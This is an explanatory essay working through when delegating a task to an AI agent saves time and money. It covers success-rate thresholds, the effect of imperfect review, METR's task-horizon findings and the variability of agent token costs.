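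Suppose an employee would need four hours for a task. Instructing the agent takes 20 minutes and reviewing its work takes 40, and the employee does the whole task by hand if the result is no good. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the employee's average time is

1 + (1 − p) · 4 hours

Delegation saves time when this is below four hours, so p must exceed 25%. That assumes the review catches every bad result. The last column below assumes instead that it misses one failure in ten, and that each missed failure costs 20 hours to put right later:

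| Agent's success rate | Employee's average time, perfect review | Employee's average time, one failure in ten missed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.0 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 50% | 3.0 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 65% | 2.4 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 80% | 1.8 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 95% | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours |

At a 50% success rate, occasionally missing a failure removes most of the benefit. If the employee couldn't check the work at all and each failure wasted 100 hours, the agent would have to succeed more than 96% of the time. METR likewise says that some critical, hard-to-verify tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%.

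The table also shows why doubling the horizon doesn't double the benefit. If the task is as long as the agent's 50% horizon, doubling that horizon raises the success rate from 50% to about 65% at a slope of 0.6. With perfect review, the employee's average time falls by a fifth, from 3.0 hours to 2.4. The actual saving may be smaller, because METR expects better agents to fail in more complicated ways that take people longer to fix.

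The four hours must be this employee's own time. A maintainer could repair a missing folder in 5 minutes, while a contractor needed 81. The contractor's time was irrelevant to the maintainer, who could easily spend longer explaining the problem to an agent and reading its answer than making the repair. METR's 2025 review of Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that an agent may also save little time on larger tasks. If a developer spent 15 minutes on instructions and review, fixed the passing results in 26 minutes and redid the others in full, the average would be about 73 minutes, compared with 78 without the agent. Such a small gain could easily become a loss, as it did in METR's developer trial that year.

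An agent's running time affects when a task is finished more than how much effort it takes, provided the employee has other work to do in the meantime. If the agent in the example runs for an hour, a successful result is ready after two hours instead of four. An employee could also start several agents at once, but if each attempt takes an hour to instruct and review, one person can handle at most eight in an eight-hour day, however fast the agents are.

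Predicting the cost of an agent's run is a new estimation problem, and the early results are poor. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) measured how many tokens (the fragments of text that providers charge for) eight models used on SWE-bench Verified problems. Token use could differ by a factor of 30 between runs of the same model on the same problem. The models' predictions of their own token use had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low. Human experts' difficulty ratings were also only weakly related to cost, so human time is unlikely to be a good predictor of what an agent's run will cost.

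These costs can change the decision. If an hour of the employee's time costs $100, delegation at a 50% success rate saves $100 per task before paying for the agent. A typical run might cost $20, but one that cost $120 would lose money despite saving time. Udinmwen reports that some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. At $100 an hour, the top of the range METR paid its engineers, that would pay for 230 hours of human work, or almost six working weeks. A company can set a spending limit for each run, but it then has to measure the agent's success rate under that limit, because the limit will stop some runs that would have succeeded.
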